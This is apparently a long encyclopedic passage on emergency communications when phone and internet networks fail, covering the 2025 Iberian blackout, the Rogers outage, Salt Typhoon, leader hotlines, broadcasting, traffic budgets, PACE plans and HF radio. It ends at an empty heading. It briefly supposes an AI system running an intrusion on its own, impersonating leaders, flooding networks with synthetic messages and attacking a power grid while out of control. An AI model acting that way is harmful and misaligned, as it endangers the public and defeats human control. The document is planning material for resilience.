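# Emergency communications when internet and cellular networks fail or are compromised

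## How phone and internet networks fail

Emergency communications are the ways people pass messages when a disaster, technical fault or attack has cut off their usual phone and internet service. A fallback is a means of communication kept ready for that purpose, such as a satellite phone in a hospital cupboard or a group of volunteers with shortwave radios. For most of the history of radio, planners mainly asked whether a fallback would work. They now also have to ask whether people can trust the messages it carries, because AI systems can find flaws in the software that runs networks and can write or voice any number of convincing messages. Planners have to start with the ordinary network for both questions, because a fallback that relies on the same parts will fail with it.

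### The path of a message

A phone sends a text message by radio to a base station, the antennas and electronics on a mast or roof that most people call a cell tower. The tower passes the message to the core network over its backhaul, a fibre, microwave or satellite link. Routers, databases and servers in the core check the sender's SIM card, look up where the recipient's phone last registered and pick a route. A message centre in the core stores the text and tries to deliver it through the recipient's operator, over another backhaul link and from another tower. If the recipient's phone is off, the centre keeps the text and tries again later.

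A call takes much the same route as a text, but it cannot be delivered later. Both phones, both towers and everything between them must work at the same time until someone hangs up, which is one reason a text sometimes gets through when a call does not. On 4G and 5G networks, voice travels as packets of data through the same kind of routers that carry web pages. A WhatsApp message also needs the app company's servers. Héctor Esteban González, who directs the telecommunications engineering school at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, told Science Media Centre Spain that a charged phone beside a working tower is still no use if a node further along the path has stopped working.

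Every step needs electricity. Backhaul also needs an unbroken cable or a clear microwave path. Towers need accurate time because neighbouring 5G cells on the same frequency often alternate between sending and receiving, and interfere with one another if their clocks differ by more than a few millionths of a second. Many towers get the time from GPS satellites. The core needs correctly configured software and staff who can access it when the configuration is wrong, though planners easily forget the staff.

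### Dead, compromised or flooded

A power cut, a severed cable, a software error or, in an extreme case, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the earth can stop a network from carrying any traffic. When this happens, users at least know that the network is down.

A compromised network still works, but an intruder can read, alter or switch off what passes through it. Nothing on the user's screen changes.

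A flooded network also works, possibly with no intruder in it, but it carries so many false messages that people can no longer find the real ones or believe them. Many of the false messages may be synthetic, meaning that an AI system generated the text, speech or imagery and someone is passing it off as human.

Remedies for one condition do little for another. Batteries restore a dead network but don't stop an intruder. Encryption hides a message's content from anyone without the key, so it protects against an intruder who reads messages but not one who shuts the network down. Authentication, which checks that a message came from its stated sender and wasn't altered on the way, helps against a flood. When a network dies, everyone turns to the fallback, but when it is compromised or flooded, somebody has to persuade people to stop trusting a service that appears to work normally.

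### Power: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

The electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. An expert panel's final report, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to several interacting faults, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. According to a summary of the report by the trade site Digital Substation, both countries lost their entire national load. Operators needed 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

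Mobile networks kept working for a while after the power failed in the 2025 Iberian blackout. Base stations in Portugal have batteries that last between two and eight hours, and generators support the cells that operators consider critical, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. In *How Spain’s Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (2025), Luke Kehoe of the measurement firm Ookla tracked the loss of service in Spain by counting phones that could find no signal. Fewer than 0.5% of users lacked service before the blackout. Small city cells with little or no battery backup failed within half an hour, and after two hours about 12% of users on the worst-hit operator had no signal. Losses then slowed for several hours, until the large masts ran out of backup power in the evening. Between 21:00 and 22:00, more than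 half of all users in many regions had no signal, and in parts of Andalusia this was still the case at 06:00 the next morning.

The shape of that curve suggests to Kehoe that operators had fitted batteries in tiers of roughly two, four and six hours. This inference is based on handset data rather than an inventory of batteries, though it fits the Portuguese range. Counting only phones without signal also understates the loss. Beck Peccoz (2025) said in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk to network engineers, that mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. A phone could show a signal but carry very little traffic, because households that had lost their Wi-Fi turned to the mobile network just as operators were shutting down 5G to save their batteries. Generators helped less than they might have because tankers could not refill them after petrol stations stopped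 working and traffic jammed the roads.

The clearest evidence that preparation mattered comes from Portugal. Figures in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) show that four operators there had very different results in the same blackout.

| Operator in Portugal | Peak share of users with no signal | Kehoe's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MEO | just over 16% | deep batteries at most sites |
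| NOS | nearly 30% | fairly deep reserves at the sites it does not share |
| Vodafone | almost 70% | uneven reserves that ran out in steps |
| DIGI | more than 90% | shallow batteries, and probably a failure in the core |

DIGI's users had no service for more than a day, long after power returned, so Kehoe suspects that the operator's core network failed as well as its towers. Vodafone was badly hit in Portugal, but in Spain its outage had the lowest peak of any operator's. A planner therefore learns little from the operator's name and has to ask about the local cell sites.

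Mobile calls to the emergency number, 112, went through wherever at least one mobile network survived, but fixed lines lost most access to it, according to the regulator's findings reported by the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025). Core internet infrastructure also lasted longer than the towers. Internet Society's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study that found traffic to this infrastructure fell by up to 70% but did not stop. Popular websites took over 20% longer to load in Morocco, which never lost power, because some of its operators sent most of their international traffic through Spain.

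Power failure is usually the cause elsewhere too. *No Power = No 1s and 0s* (York, 2024) lists nationwide power failures in Ecuador, Kenya, Senegal and Venezuela within three months, each of which disrupted most or all of the country's internet. *Keeping people connected during disasters requires looking beyond network coverage* (Turner, 2026) reports that after Hurricane Helene in 2024, one reporting area in North Carolina had 622 cell sites out because of power problems and seven because of physical damage. By contrast, York describes a community network in Nepal that stayed up through a flood on solar-charged batteries.

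Spain's government promised in June 2026 to make operators keep mobile coverage running for four hours in a power cut. The planned decree would extend that coverage to 75% of the population by the third year and require 12 hours of backup for regional facilities and 24 for national control centres, according to *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). The caretaker government that followed a general election is unlikely to approve the decree, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Las telecos se libran por ahora de instalar baterías*. In the blackout of 28 April 2025, four hours of backup would have run out at about 4:30 pm, some five hours before the worst of the outage.

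### Software: the Rogers outage of July 2022

More than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, lost mobile, home phone and internet service on 8 July 2022, even though the company had all the electricity it needed. Most were without service for about a day. The fullest public account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultants' review for the Canadian regulator based mainly on Rogers' own answers.

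Routers use tables of routes to determine where to send each packet. In the Rogers network, distribution routers connected the customers' side to the core, and a filter limited how many routes they passed inward. At 4:43 a.m., during the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade, staff deleted that filter while cleaning up configuration files. The distribution routers then began sending the internet's full list of routes into the core. The core routers had no limit on how much routing data they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and began to fail within two minutes. Mobile and fixed services both stopped because they shared the same core.

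Rogers had a procedure for catching such mistakes. The company had rated the upgrade as high risk at the outset, but after the earlier phases went well, its risk algorithm downgraded the sixth phase to low risk, which meant no laboratory test and no senior approval.

The repair went slowly because engineers normally reached the routers through a management network that ran over the crashed core. The control centre had no line from another provider. Rogers had to send people to the sites, and because most staff carried Rogers phones, it also had to send them competitors' SIM cards so they could communicate. The engineers had no error logs at first, and they had made several changes that night, any of which might have been to blame. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. At six in the morning, the chief technology officer had warned the two main rivals, Bell and TELUS, of possible cyberattacks,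 which suggests that Rogers did not yet know whether the outage came from its own mistake or from sabotage.

The customers' phones, the engineers' phones and the repair tools all had a common dependency, a single component on which several supposedly independent links rely. Rogers has since built a separate management network, bought outside connections for its control centre and given its incident team phones on other networks.

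Emergency calls fared worse than they would in Portugal three years later. The Rogers towers still had power and kept transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to a rival network for 9-1-1 calls. A tower that keeps transmitting without a working core network can therefore be worse for emergency calls than no tower. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment when the core briefly recovered, and some newer phones switched networks automatically. Public warnings reached the Rogers alert platform but went no further. The published review redacts the share of 9-1-1 calls that failed, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm the failures did.

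### Intrusion: Salt Typhoon

Analysts use the name Salt Typhoon for a hacking group that US officials link to China. Its campaign against telecom companies came to light in 2024, and no customer lost service. Fortune (2024) reported early that December that the hackers had collected the dates, times and recipients of many people's calls and texts. They had also obtained call audio and the content of texts for a much smaller number of people, many of them in government or politics. An FBI official said that most people in the larger group were probably in the Washington area, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Later that month, Fortune (2024) reported a ninth American telecom victim. Chinese officials have called the allegations disinformation, according to Profit's *US adds 9th telcom to list of companies hacked*.

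The known scale of hacking by China's Salt Typhoon group grew in August 2025, when the FBI counted at least 200 American companies among the victims, and others in 80 countries (Whittaker, 2025). A joint advisory from CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners said the intruders were hard to remove because they worked in large backbone routers, which operators find difficult to monitor, and often modified the routers' software and settings to stay hidden. In many cases the agencies could not establish how the hackers first got in, a gap that the law firm Perkins Coie highlights in *Salt Typhoon Cyberattacks*. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, said the group still posed a broad threat to government and business (CyberScoop, 2026).

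All of this is spying, and in none of these accounts did the group alter messages or shut down a network. Its access would probably have allowed it to do either, though. Rogers lost its whole network because someone deleted one filter from its routers, and these intruders were also changing router settings. An AI system running an intrusion by itself might do the same. In December 2024, CISA advised senior officials to move to end-to-end encrypted apps, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. The encryption protects messages from eavesdropping, but the apps stop working if the intruder shuts down the network.

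Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of failure they are seeing. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US air traffic authority, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency, and conspiracy theories spread on social media. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

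### Radio basics and the four fallbacks

Nearly every fallback uses radio at some point, and what each can do depends on some basic physics. A radio wave's frequency is the number of times it oscillates per second, and its wavelength in metres is 300 divided by its frequency in megahertz (MHz, millions of oscillations per second). High-frequency (HF) radio, from 3 to 30 MHz, has wavelengths of 100 to 10 metres. Very-high-frequency (VHF) and ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio, from 30 to 3,000 MHz, has wavelengths of 10 metres to 10 centimetres. Handheld radios and many mobile phone bands use VHF or UHF frequencies.

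A radio's range depends heavily on its frequency. VHF and UHF signals travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block them. Over flat ground, their maximum range in kilometres is about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. Two people holding radios at 1.5 metres can reach each other over about 10 kilometres at best, and far less in a city. Putting one antenna on a 30-metre mast extends the range to about 27 kilometres. HF signals can travel farther because the ionosphere, the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere, can bend them back to earth hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

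Bandwidth is the width of the range of frequencies a signal occupies, and it limits how fast the signal can carry data. Claude Shannon's formula for the maximum rate is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a signal ten times stronger than the noise, a 3-kilohertz HF voice channel can carry at most about 10,000 bits per second, while a 20-megahertz 4G channel can carry about 69 million. At that limit, the HF channel takes roughly a tenth of a second to send a short text and nearly 40 minutes to send a three-megabyte photograph, and real equipment is slower. HF users cannot simply take wider channels, because the whole world shares the HF band, which is only 27 megahertz wide.

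Four families of fallback make different bargains with these limits:

- HF radio carries voice and short data messages directly between distant stations, with no tower or cable in between.
- Amateur radio adds people: licensed volunteers who run their own HF, VHF and UHF stations and pass messages for others.
- Satellite links connect a terminal (the user's dish, handset or modem) to a spacecraft overhead, and some of them are fast enough for video.
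- Mesh networks let users' devices relay each other's messages over short hops, without towers.

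## Deciding who must be reached and how much must be said

The first step in planning is to list who must communicate, what they need to say and how soon each message has to arrive. A planner who starts by comparing radios and satellite terminals will probably buy the wrong ones. Greg Hauser, who coordinated North Carolina's emergency communications during Hurricane Helene in September 2024, warns in Domestic Preparedness' *Bridging Communication Gaps* that nobody should expect to find 20 satellite phones or 100 satellite internet terminals in a catastrophe. He advises leaders to ask what specific problem they want to solve.

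The day after Hurricane Helene, 17 emergency call centres could not receive 911 calls. As designed, the state's 911 network diverted calls from people who still had mobile service to centres hundreds of miles away. Staff there could answer, but they had no ready way to pass the details back to rescuers near the caller. Coordinators had to improvise a system to collect the reports, sort them by urgency and send them back by public-safety radio or temporary satellite links. Listing who needed to send information to whom would probably have exposed this gap before the storm.

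Most of the traffic a fallback must carry falls into three classes. The deadlines below are examples that a planner would replace with local ones.

| Traffic | Who communicates | Typical message | Deadline | Main demand on the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between national leaders | A few people in each government | A paragraph explaining an incident or intention | Minutes | Certainty about the sender |
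| Among responders and infrastructure staff | Tens to thousands of sites | Status reports, fuel requests, repair instructions | Minutes to hours | Room for many stations to send and receive |
| From authorities to the public | One sender and up to millions of listeners | A warning, then instructions | Minutes for the warning, hours for updates | Reception on cheap devices without mains power |

Hauser divides the messages differently, also including those from the public to the government and between members of the public. Few authorities can give every household a two-way fallback. A resident's call for help therefore usually joins the responders' traffic when someone with a working radio writes it down, and the planner has to leave capacity for it.

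### Hotlines between national leaders

Leaders in a crisis may need to exchange only a few sentences, but they need them quickly and must know who wrote them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington handed its telegrams to a messenger. The ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would go straight to the telegraph office (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The two governments agreed on a direct hotline in 1963. It originally carried typed text rather than voice, and leaders used it to try to prevent escalation during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

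Washington and Moscow also set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers under a 1987 agreement. The centers work around the clock and exchange arms control notices in a short, fixed format, according to Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026). The format matters because officials have to decide what they will report, and in what words, while conditions are calm.

A working hotline is of little use if the other side doesn't answer. The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military one since 2008. In 2020 American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the military line to reassure a Chinese counterpart. But Ruhl notes that China ignored such channels in other crises, including the 2023 spy balloon dispute. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much hotlines have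 helped, because governments classify most of the communications.

Some pairs of nuclear-armed states have no direct line, and no hotline connects more than two such states, according to *About CATALINK*, by the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK to fill those gaps. It is intended for the leaders of the nine nuclear-armed states or officials they appoint, and would supplement existing hotlines.

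In the three-part design, a leader would type a message on the Puck, a simple text-only device, and the Broker would choose a route for it. One available route would be ROCCS, an always-on global mesh network that uses several radio frequencies and other channels, so a message could go around a damaged link. The designers aim to deliver messages within minutes, which even a very slow link can do if the message is short.

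CATALINK would guard against impostors by requiring governments' representatives to exchange encryption keys in person, long before a crisis. Two governments that had not done this could not exchange messages. An AI system able to imitate a president's voice would still lack the key. A stolen key or a tampered device would defeat this protection, so each state would build its own hardware from a public design, using suppliers it trusts. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes the aim as "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible. Engineers can inspect a small program line by line and use mathematical proofs to check that it does what they intended.

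The shared network, ROCCS, may be harder to achieve than the device, the Puck. A state could build a Puck alone, but rivals would have to own, maintain and upgrade ROCCS together. Participants at meetings organized by the Institute for Security and Technology conceived CATALINK in 2019. In 2025, the institute announced that the Swiss and German foreign ministries would support it through 2027. Neither country has nuclear weapons. *The CATALINK Brief*, which the institute published in May 2026, names no nuclear-armed state among the backers and says the project is seeking more state supporters. CATALINK remains a design with prototype code, so planners cannot count on it yet.

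Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel might let one government explain, for example, that an AI system attacking the other's power grid was out of control and not acting on orders. Without that explanation, the other government might take the attack for an act of war.

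Very little about the channel is public. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by 17 November neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert. The agreement has no means of enforcement or verification, and Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats it as a voluntary way to reduce misunderstanding rather than as arms control. The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then spoke of an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention progress on the channel.

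Al-Sayed points to a more basic problem, which is that a government knows what its own missiles are doing but may not know what the most advanced AI systems are doing, because private companies run them. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them. A government can't use a hotline to warn others about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the list of users for this channel has to start with someone inside the AI companies who has a duty to call the government. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, because past US-Chinese contacts lasted longest under those conditions. Regular use would also give officials a chance to find out before an emergency that a line is dead or that nobody answers.

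### Broadcasting to the public

A broadcast takes the same airtime however many people listen, while two-way links fill up as more people use them. This makes one-way radio the natural way to warn the public when phones fail. Phone alerts can't replace it because a handset must be in contact with a mobile network to receive them. On 29 September 2024, two days after Hurricane Helene struck, mobile companies reported a complete loss of voice and data service in 11 North Carolina counties.

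Domestic Preparedness describes how emergency managers there gave instructions on local AM and FM radio. Residents who could still reach the stations called in to report stranded neighbours and to let relatives know they were alive. Many stations lost mains power, and the state had to prioritize fuel for their generators. A planner who relies on a broadcaster should find out how long its fuel will last and who will deliver more.

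AM stations mostly broadcast between about 0.5 and 1.7 MHz, below the HF band. Waves at these frequencies follow the ground, so a powerful station can cover a radius of 100 kilometres or more by day, and the ionosphere carries the signal much farther at night. FM uses VHF and covers a smaller area. Shortwave uses HF and can reach listeners from a transmitter in another country, which is valuable if an invader or a disaster has silenced every local transmitter.

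When Russia attacked Kyiv's television tower in March 2022, the BBC added four hours a day of shortwave programmes for Ukraine, according to The SWLing Post, a blog for radio hobbyists. Its editor argues that a portable receiver can run for weeks or months on one set of batteries and leaves no record of what its owner heard, but admits that most people under 40 have probably never used shortwave. A government that plans to use shortwave has to get receivers into homes beforehand and publish the frequencies and times on paper.

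Even people who can receive a signal may not learn what happened. During the Iberian blackout, a listener in Madrid found several national FM stations missing and picked up amateur operators discussing the power cut on shortwave. The operators said the blackout had also hit France, where the grid had not collapsed, and the listener could find nothing about the cause or when power would return. Authorities need to prepare a message and tell people when to expect the next one, or rumours will spread.

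In the United States, the disaster agency FEMA has equipped more than 70 radio stations, called Primary Entry Point stations, so that the president can address the country if ordinary networks fail. These stations have backup generators, weeks of fuel and separate links to FEMA, and some have shelters to protect their equipment from an electromagnetic pulse. Their signals reach roughly nine in ten Americans directly, and other stations can pick up and relay the warning. An intruder who took control of such a system could send a false alert to just as many people.

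Many households already own a battery-powered receiver in their car, but some manufacturers have stopped fitting AM radio, particularly in electric models, whose motors and electronics can interfere with reception. The AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act would require it in new vehicles, according to NewsRadio WIOD's *AM Radio Bill Passes House, Awaits Senate Approval* (2026). *Radio Celebrates as House Passes AM For Every Vehicle Act* (Coats, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill in September 2026, leaving the Senate little time before the midterm recess. Broadcasters have a commercial interest in the bill, but North Carolina's experience supports their safety argument, provided that the local station still has fuel.

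### A traffic budget for responders

Message volume is a harder problem for responders and infrastructure staff, because many stations need to send over the same link. A traffic budget compares the airtime their messages need with the airtime available. It takes only a few lines of arithmetic and can rule out a link before anyone pays for it.

Suppose a water utility has 50 sites, and each must send headquarters a 500-character report every four hours. At eight bits per character, the sites produce 50 × 500 × 8 = 200,000 bits in each period. Only one site can transmit at a time on a shared channel, so the time needed to send all the reports is the number of bits divided by the throughput, which is the useful data the link delivers per second after errors, repeats and waiting.

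| Method | Assumed speed | Time for all 50 reports | Share of the four hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data at the higher rate | 200 bits per second | About 17 minutes | 7% |
| Data at the lower rate | 50 bits per second | About 67 minutes | 28% |
| Dictated voice | Five minutes per report | 250 minutes | 104% |

A round of voice reports would take ten minutes longer than the interval between rounds, even if every operator is ready on time and nobody makes a mistake, so the backlog would keep growing. If headquarters also sends each site a reply of the same length, all the times double. Both data links could still finish in time, but voice would need more than eight hours.

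These speeds assume a poor link and careful dictation. Five minutes for 500 characters, or some 80 words, is about 17 words a minute, a plausible pace for someone writing a message by hand and confirming it. The data rates are far below what good HF equipment can achieve. An engineer quoted on The SWLing Post gives 240 kilobytes per second for a military system using a 48-kilohertz channel. The unit should almost certainly be kilobits, because by Shannon's formula kilobytes would require a signal about a trillion times stronger than the noise, while kilobits require one only 31 times stronger. At 240 kilobits per second, all 50 reports would take less than a second. Since the possible times range from under a second to over an hour, a planner has to measure throughput on the actual link, preferably when conditions are poor.

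Availability matters as much as speed. If the ionosphere supports the path for only one hour in four, the utility has 60 minutes of airtime in each four-hour period, and its traffic, which takes 67 minutes to send at 50 bits per second, no longer fits. The utility also needs spare airtime for repeated messages, urgent calls and residents' requests for help.

Shortening the messages is usually cheaper than buying a faster radio. The utility could replace free text with a numbered form for water level, fuel, damage and urgent needs. A 100-character report would take about a minute to dictate at the same pace, so all 50 sites could report by voice in 50 minutes. One three-megabyte photograph would take 33 hours to send over the 200-bit-per-second link. If engineers need photographs to make repairs, the list should include them, and the utility will need a satellite link or a driver to carry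 them on a memory card.

### When to move to the next link

A PACE plan lists a group's communication links in the order people should try them: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. The method comes from the US military, and many civilian emergency agencies now use it. The water utility might adopt the following plan.

| Step | Link | Move to the next step when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary | Mobile phones and email | Two scheduled check-ins in a row fail |
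| Alternate | Satellite terminal | Two attempts to reach headquarters fail |
| Contingency | VHF radio through a hilltop relay | Two attempts to reach headquarters fail |
| Emergency | HF data at 50 bits per second | No further link; keep trying at fixed times |

The third column is needed because a failed link cannot carry the instruction to abandon it. Every operator has to know the trigger beforehand and act on it without being told. A printed card beside the radio should give the trigger, the frequencies and the times to listen. Headquarters has to monitor all four links throughout, because one site may lose its mobile service while the other 49 still have theirs.

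The message deadline determines how quickly the triggers must work. If the reports must arrive within four hours and the emergency link needs 67 minutes to carry them, 173 minutes remain for three moves, or at most about 57 minutes each, including the time to set up the next device. Hourly check-ins would be too slow, because if the mobile network failed just after one, almost two hours would pass before staff had missed the next two. The first move would then use most of the 173 minutes.

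The order also provides less protection than it seems to if several steps depend on the same component, as they did on the core network in the Rogers outage. If the utility's satellite terminal and hilltop relay share a generator, both fail when its fuel runs out.

Missed check-ins show that a network is down, but every check-in may succeed on a network that is compromised. Someone must therefore have the authority to order sites onto another link on suspicion alone. That person must be able to send the order over a link other than the suspect one, because an intruder could block an order sent over the suspect network or forge one that directs everyone to a link the intruder controls. Sites should listen on the alternate link at fixed times every day, even when their phones seem to work, and return to the primary only when headquarters tells them to over a link they still trust.

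## Long-distance contact by high-frequency radio

The last step in the water utility's plan was an HF data link between headquarters and the remote sites. Plans often put HF last because it is slow and takes some skill, but it needs no equipment between the two stations, so an intruder who controls the phone network or a satellite company's computers cannot switch it off. HF links depend on the ionosphere, which changes by the hour, and an operator who picks the wrong frequency for the time of day may hear nothing even though the radio works.

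### How the ionosphere returns a signal

Ultraviolet light and X-rays from the Sun knock electrons loose from atoms in the thin air above about 50 kilometres. A radio wave makes these free electrons oscillate, and where there are enough of them, they bend the wave back towards the ground. Space Weather Services' *Introduction to HF radio propagation* (2016), a guide from Australia's government forecasters, divides this part of the atmosphere, the ionosphere, into regions that radio operators usually call layers.

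| Layer | Height | By day | At night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 50 to 90 km | Absorbs HF signals, especially low frequencies | Disappears |
| E | 90 to 140 km | Bends the lower HF frequencies | Almost disappears |
| F | Above 140 km | Bends the highest frequencies and gives the longest range | Remains, but weakens until dawn |

The D layer absorbs signals because its air is dense enough that electrons set oscillating by the wave keep hitting molecules, which turns the wave's energy into heat. Every 10 decibels (dB) of loss cuts a signal's power to a tenth. The loss in decibels is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so a 3.5 MHz signal loses about four times as many decibels as a 7 MHz signal. The F layer persists after sunset because its air is so thin that a free electron typically survives for 20 minutes, compared with 20 seconds in the E layer.

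An ionospheric layer needs more free electrons to reflect higher frequencies. The critical frequency is the highest frequency the layer reflects when a signal is sent straight up. In hertz, it is about 9√N, where N is the number of free electrons per cubic metre at the layer's densest point. A critical frequency of 8 MHz requires about 800 billion electrons per cubic metre, and 4 MHz requires a quarter as many.

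A signal that meets the layer at a slant needs less bending to return to Earth, so the layer can return frequencies above the critical one. The maximum usable frequency is the highest that works over a given path at a given time. Below the lowest usable frequency, the D layer absorbs too much of the signal for it to be read above the noise. A more powerful transmitter can reduce the lowest usable frequency but cannot raise the maximum, because a signal above the maximum passes through the layer into space at any strength.

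One bounce off the F layer can cover 3,000 kilometres or more. On longer paths, the signal has to reflect off the ground and go up again. Between Sydney and Singapore, about 6,300 kilometres apart, it needs at least two hops.

### Frequencies for a 400-kilometre path

Suppose the utility's headquarters is 400 kilometres from a pumping station and the F layer is 300 kilometres up. The curve of the earth hardly matters at this distance, so the signal's path forms two right-angled triangles with the ground, each 200 kilometres long and 300 kilometres high. The signal travels √(200² + 300²), or about 361 kilometres, to reach the layer. The maximum usable frequency is the critical frequency multiplied by the ratio of that distance to the layer's height, which is 361/300, or about 1.2.

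| | Day | Night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical frequency | 8 MHz | 4 MHz |
| Maximum usable frequency | 9.6 MHz | 4.8 MHz |
| With a 15% safety margin | 8.2 MHz | 4.1 MHz |
| Amateur band to use | 7 MHz | 3.5 to 4 MHz |

Operators leave a margin below the highest usable frequency because the ionosphere varies from day to day. During the day, they also try to stay near the top of the usable range, because the D layer weakens a 3.5 MHz signal much more than a 7 MHz signal. A utility with its own licence would ask the regulator for channels near these bands.

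If the operator at headquarters stays on 7 MHz after dark, the pumping station loses contact. The weakened F layer returns only signals that reach it at a shallow angle, and these first come back to earth almost 900 kilometres away. The ground wave, which follows the surface, fades out within about 100 kilometres over land. The pumping station is in the skip zone between these distances, where neither signal arrives, although someone 1,000 kilometres away may hear headquarters perfectly. The operator can restore contact by switching to a lower frequency, but not by increasing power.

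The signal has to leave the antenna at about 56 degrees above the horizon to land 400 kilometres away. Operators call this steep transmission near-vertical incidence skywave, or NVIS. Below the critical frequency it leaves no skip zone, so it covers everything from the next valley out to a few hundred kilometres, a range that handheld VHF radios cannot reach. The British radio amateur G4NSJ points out in *HF radio propagation the ionosphere* that the signal goes up and comes down on the far side of a mountain.

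The antenna can be a horizontal wire half a wavelength long, about 20 metres for 7 MHz and 40 metres for 3.75 MHz, strung 5 to 10 metres above the ground. A vertical whip on a vehicle works poorly for this because it sends most of its energy towards the horizon.

The critical frequency is lowest just before dawn. If it drops to 2.5 MHz, the highest usable frequency for this path is 3 MHz, and neither of the utility's bands works. The utility needs either another channel near 2 MHz, with a longer antenna, or a reporting schedule that avoids those hours.

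Forecasters measure the critical frequency with ionosondes, radars that send pulses straight up and record which frequencies come back. They publish the results online, so operators can't read them during an internet outage. Planners should therefore print the predicted frequencies for each month and hour beforehand. Operators can check these predictions by listening to time-signal stations such as WWV in Colorado, which transmits on 2.5, 5, 10, 15 and 20 MHz. WWV's signals test only the path from Colorado, but they show roughly which part of the HF range is usable.

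### Voice, Morse and data

Once operators have a working frequency, they must then choose how to send the message. The times in the table below are for the 500-character report from the traffic budget. For the two fast data modes, they exclude the seconds needed to connect and confirm receipt. Signal strength is relative to the noise in an ordinary voice channel.

| Method | Speed | Signal needed | Time for one report | Needed besides a radio and antenna |
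| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictated voice | About 17 words a minute | About 10 dB above the noise | 5 minutes | Nothing |
| Morse | About 20 words a minute | About 10 dB below the noise | 4 minutes | A key, and a trained operator at each end |
| JS8Call, normal speed | About 16 words a minute | About 24 dB below the noise | 5 minutes | Computer, free software and an accurate clock |
| VARA | Up to 7,000 bits per second | At least 9 dB above the noise at top speed | Under a second at top speed | Windows computer and a licence |
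| PACTOR-4 | Up to 10,500 bits per second | At least 13 dB above the noise at top speed | Under a second at top speed | Computer and a special modem |

The signal figures for voice, Morse and JS8Call are operators' rules of thumb. Those for VARA and PACTOR are theoretical minimums from Shannon's formula, so real modems need a stronger signal. VARA and PACTOR both slow down automatically when the signal weakens.

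The JS8Call program sends typed messages as slow tones in a channel only 50 hertz wide. The narrow channel lets in very little noise, and the program can recover text from a signal with about 1/250 of the noise power. Many stations can read the same transmission. The program sends in 15-second slots, so the computers' clocks must agree to within a second or two. Most computers set their clocks over the internet, so during an outage the operator needs another time source, such as a GPS receiver or a time-signal station.

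VARA and PACTOR connect two stations at a time. The sender transmits a block of data, and the receiver's modem confirms it or asks for a repeat. The main difficulty for both is that copies of the same signal take slightly different routes through the ionosphere and overlap when they arrive. *VARA Modem for APRS*, by the radio amateur 9M2PJU, describes how VARA divides the data among up to 52 tones, each carrying data slowly enough to tolerate the overlap. PACTOR-4 has ten speed levels and a filter that adapts to the overlapping copies, according to *PACTOR-4*, a page by SCS, the German company that makes the modems. That page is also the source of the top speed above.

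The amount of correct data that gets through a poor channel is a better test than a maker's stated top speed. *A Winlink Digital Mode Performance Comparison* (2020) measured this with a simulator that added noise and overlapping copies of the signal, counting only the bytes that remained after error correction and repeats. According to a summary by Winlink (2020), an email system that amateurs run over radio, the PACTOR modems did very well, and the much cheaper VARA did especially well across the conditions tested. ARDOP, an alternative, was slower and less reliable when signals were weak and overlapping.

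According to the Canadian Sun Coast Amateur Radio Club Society, a PACTOR modem costs $2,100 and a VARA licence costs $70. Unlicensed copies of VARA are limited to 175 bits per second, which would still be fast enough to send all 50 of the utility's reports in about 19 minutes if the link held. VARA's protocol is closed, so outsiders cannot easily check how it works. ARDOP is open and has a top speed of 1,336 bits per second. Voice and Morse need no computer, which makes them valuable when staff suspect that an intruder has gained access to their laptops.

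### Letting the radio find the frequency

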